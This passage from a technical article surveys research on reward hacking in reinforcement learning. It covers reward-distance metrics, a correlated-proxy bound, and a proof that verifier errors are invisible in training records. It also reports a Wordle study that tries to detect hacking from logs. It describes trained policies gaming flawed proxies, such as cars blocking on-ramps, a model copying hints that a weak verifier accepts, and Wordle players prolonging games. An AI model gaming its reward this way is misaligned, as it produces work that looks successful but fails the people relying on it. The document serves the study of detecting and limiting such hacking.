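| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture of both | True return after training |
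|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Random behaviour rarely got past the wall to the false goal, and the expert did not go there. Tests on either kind of behaviour alone therefore rated Mirage as closer to the true reward than the learned reward was. Testing on a mixture of the two revealed the problem, because the expert moves got past the wall and the random moves strayed from the direct path. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any test that treats the reward as a black box can make predictions only about the situations visited during the test.

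STARC, the later method, also accounts for which situations can follow each action, then scales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies the same way. It gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the STARC distance is large, some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and substantially lower the true one. EPIC lacks this guarantee, and its upper bound is weaker because it depends on the size of the reward's values, which can be much larger than the gap between policies.

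STARC also did better in experiments. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, its distance correlated with the actual loss at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. But these environments had only 32 states, so the distances could be calculated exactly, which nobody can do over all the answers a language model could write. In a simulated robot-arm task, the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples, and a reward equivalent to the true one got an estimate of 0.90 instead of 0. The opposite reward got 1.71, so the estimates still put the rewards in the right order.

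Both methods need the true reward, or something close to it, as a reference. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest using a reward model trained on a large human dataset instead. If a candidate is 0.05 from this stand-in and the stand-in is 0.20 from the truth, the candidate is between 0.15 and 0.25 from the truth. But someone still has to establish how far the stand-in is from the truth. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping reward models built by different methods and trusting the larger groups. But reward models can agree because they share a bias, as the ones Eisenstein and colleagues studied did.

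### A correlation that breaks under training

Developers can realistically check whether a proxy correlates with the true reward on the initial policy's behaviour, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from that check.

One traffic simulation has a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The true reward is shorter total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed clearly goes with shorter commutes. But when researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic sped up, while drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps this way, so data on ordinary driving contained almost no evidence about this failure.

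They also prove how far a correlation can be trusted. Let r be the correlation on the initial policy's answers. If both gains are in standard deviations of the initial policy's scores, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here the chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the new policy's answers, minus one. It grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes common.

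For best-of-N with continuous scores, χ² is N²/(2N − 1) − 1. Suppose the proxy's scores are bell-shaped and r is 0.9. At N = 16, the proxy gain is 1.77 standard deviations and χ² is 7.3, so the true gain is at least 0.66. The guaranteed gain falls to 0.41 at N = 32, and at N = 64 no gain is guaranteed. If training instead moves all the probability onto an exploit that had a one-in-ten-thousand probability before training, χ² is 9,999. The proxy gain would then have to exceed 44 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement.

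The guarantee also depends on knowing r exactly. If the exploit is the reward's only error and the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, r is about 0.9998. A sample that misses the exploit gives an estimate of exactly 1. The formula would then imply that the true gain equals the proxy gain however far the policy moves.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend training with a penalty on the square root of χ², which becomes weaker as r rises. They tested it in five environments, including preference tuning of a language model, with a larger reward model as the true reward. There, the initial policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation between runs, so the result supports using a penalty much more clearly than replacing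 KL with χ².

Limiting how much each action changes may not be enough for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step eventually left patients with dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in the situations the policy reached improved on the initial policy, but penalizing changes in each action did not.

### What the training record can't reveal

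Even a complete record of training may not show which accepted answers are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The result holds even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict, weight and gradient, provided it contains no other information about correctness.

Suppose a test suite accepts two programs that differ only when the input is empty. Program A returns an empty list, and program B raises an error. B is wrong if the user wants a list, and A is wrong if the user wants an error. The tests give both programs the same reward, so training would produce the same record whichever behavior the user wants. A monitor that uses only this record must judge B the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

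For the same reason, no method that relies only on the record, including a penalty such as KL, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. A change to training that makes B less common reduces errors in one case and correct answers in the other. Running the verifier on more answers before training doesn't help, because the extra verdicts come from the same source.

The paper doesn't claim that every monitor fails. Information from outside the record can settle the question, such as a person's knowledge that a lone brace is not an answer to an arithmetic problem, or an audit in which someone checks whether accepted answers are correct.

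An experiment with Qwen2-0.5B measured how much audits can add. The task was to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

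They then added a correction that makes audited errors less likely, adjusted so that it doesn't work against the overall acceptance rate. Auditing every accepted answer led to 97.2% of the model's answers being correct, and auditing a random quarter of them led to 95.2%. The proof assumes that the audits cover every error the policy makes, so the 95.2% result is better than the theory guarantees. The audits were done during training, on the changing policy's own answers. Auditing the initial policy's answers would give the same kind of information, but only about errors the policy already makes.

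### Judging a new policy from old answers

Once a trained policy exists, a tester can sometimes estimate its quality from answers that an earlier policy wrote. This is called off-policy evaluation. The tester takes a weighted average of the old answers' scores. Each answer's weight, called an importance weight, is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

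Suppose the old policy wrote 80 short answers with an average score of 0.7 and 20 long ones with an average of 0.5. The new policy writes 40% short answers and 60% long ones. Each short answer gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each long one gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. Without running the new policy, we can estimate its average score as (80 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 20 × 3 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.58.

The effective sample size shows how many of the old answers really contribute:

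effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In this example, the effective sample size is 100² / 200 = 50, or 0.50 as a share of the 100 answers. Suppose instead that the new policy uses the one-in-ten-thousand exploit 90% of the time, and the tester has 2,000 old answers. If one of them contains the exploit, its weight is 9,000 and the others weigh 0.1 each, so the effective sample size is about 1.

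There is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 answers contains the exploit. In that case, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 2,000, the maximum, even though the sample contains no information about 90% of the new policy's answers. The tester can still notice a problem, because the weights average 0.1 when they should average about 1.

A tester can do part of this calculation before training, using only the initial policy's answers and their scores. At the RL optimum, each answer's weight is proportional to exp(r/β), where r is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the effective share of the sample is exp(−1/β²), which is 37% at β = 1, 1.8% at β = 0.5 and practically zero at β = 0.2. When the penalty is weak, the initial policy's answers therefore contain almost no evidence about the optimum.

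*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory study posted on LessWrong in 2026, tried to use effective sample size to detect reward hacking. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to play Wordle with a fixed list of 156 words, so that every probability could be calculated exactly. The true score was higher for solving the puzzle in fewer guesses, while the flawed proxy overvalued letters that were in the word but in the wrong place. The author recorded 2,000 games by an ordinary policy that picked a random word 15% of the time, and used them to estimate the proxy scores of other policies. The author decided in advance to treat any estimate with an effective share below 0.05 as unreliable.

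| Policy | Actual proxy score | Estimate from old games | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally with other settings | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397 | 0.64 |
| Trained on the flawed proxy, not hacking | 0.382 | 0.396 | 0.48 |
| Worse player | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 |
| Much better player | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 |
| Mild hacker | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 |
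| Severe hacker | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 |

The effective share was 0.00 for all three hacking policies evaluated, but it also fell below the threshold for the much better player. A low share therefore shows only that a policy has moved far from the old one. The share collapses easily because weights multiply over a game. If the new policy chooses a word 90% of the time and the old one chooses it only by random exploration, the weight is about 940 for one such guess and 880,000 for two.

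The author also compared one hacker with a harmless policy that had moved about as far. None of six statistics based on the weights met the study's criterion for detecting hacking rather than how far a policy had moved. The share of words that the old policy almost never chose was more promising, at no more than 0.05 for the harmless policies, 0.12 for the worse player and 0.15 or 0.16 for the hackers. The author notes that a hacker that kept to familiar words would break this pattern. The study evaluated each policy with only one random seed. Its hackers had learned by imitating a scripted player, so they may differ from policies that discover a hack in training.

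Direct tests can also mislead. The hacker that solved more games than the model it started from (64.5%, up from 53.0%) took longer, and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. A tester who measured only the share of games solved would have called it an improvement.

### How far the worst cases apply

The usual reply to the impossibility results is that training starts from a particular model and moves the policy a limited distance. The hackability theorem counts any pair of policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders, even if training would never reach them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". In their example, the proxy reward for a robot learning to wash dishes might undervalue solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to discover how to do that.

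The Wordle study offers some evidence for this reply. Before making hackers by imitation, the author tried seven times to produce one by reinforcement learning on flawed proxies and failed each time. In the sixth attempt, a fast solver earned about 2 points, and playing for the proxy could earn about 1.2 more. The policy began to drag out its games during training but had stopped by the end. Removing the KL penalty in the seventh attempt didn't produce a hacker either. Similarly, two of the eight biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted in rubric rewards went unexploited.

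Whether training improves correctness can depend on how many of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. In the simulation from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, correctness rose throughout when 10% of the accepted answers were initially wrong. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when half were. A tester could measure this share on the initial policy's answers, although the thresholds would be different for another model or task.

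A limit on distance from the starting policy is most reassuring when the training recipe enforces it. Suppose an exploit appears in one in ten thousand of the starting policy's answers to a prompt. If KL divergence on that prompt can't exceed 1 nat, the exploit can make up at most about 16% of the trained policy's answers. If χ² divergence can't exceed 1, the maximum is about 1%. These limits apply even to exploits that no test has found.

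These limits restrict useful learning just as much. If the initial policy solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, the same χ² limit would cap its success rate after training at about 1%. Developers often use reinforcement learning to make rare successes common, and in those cases they can't rely on the policy staying close to where it started.
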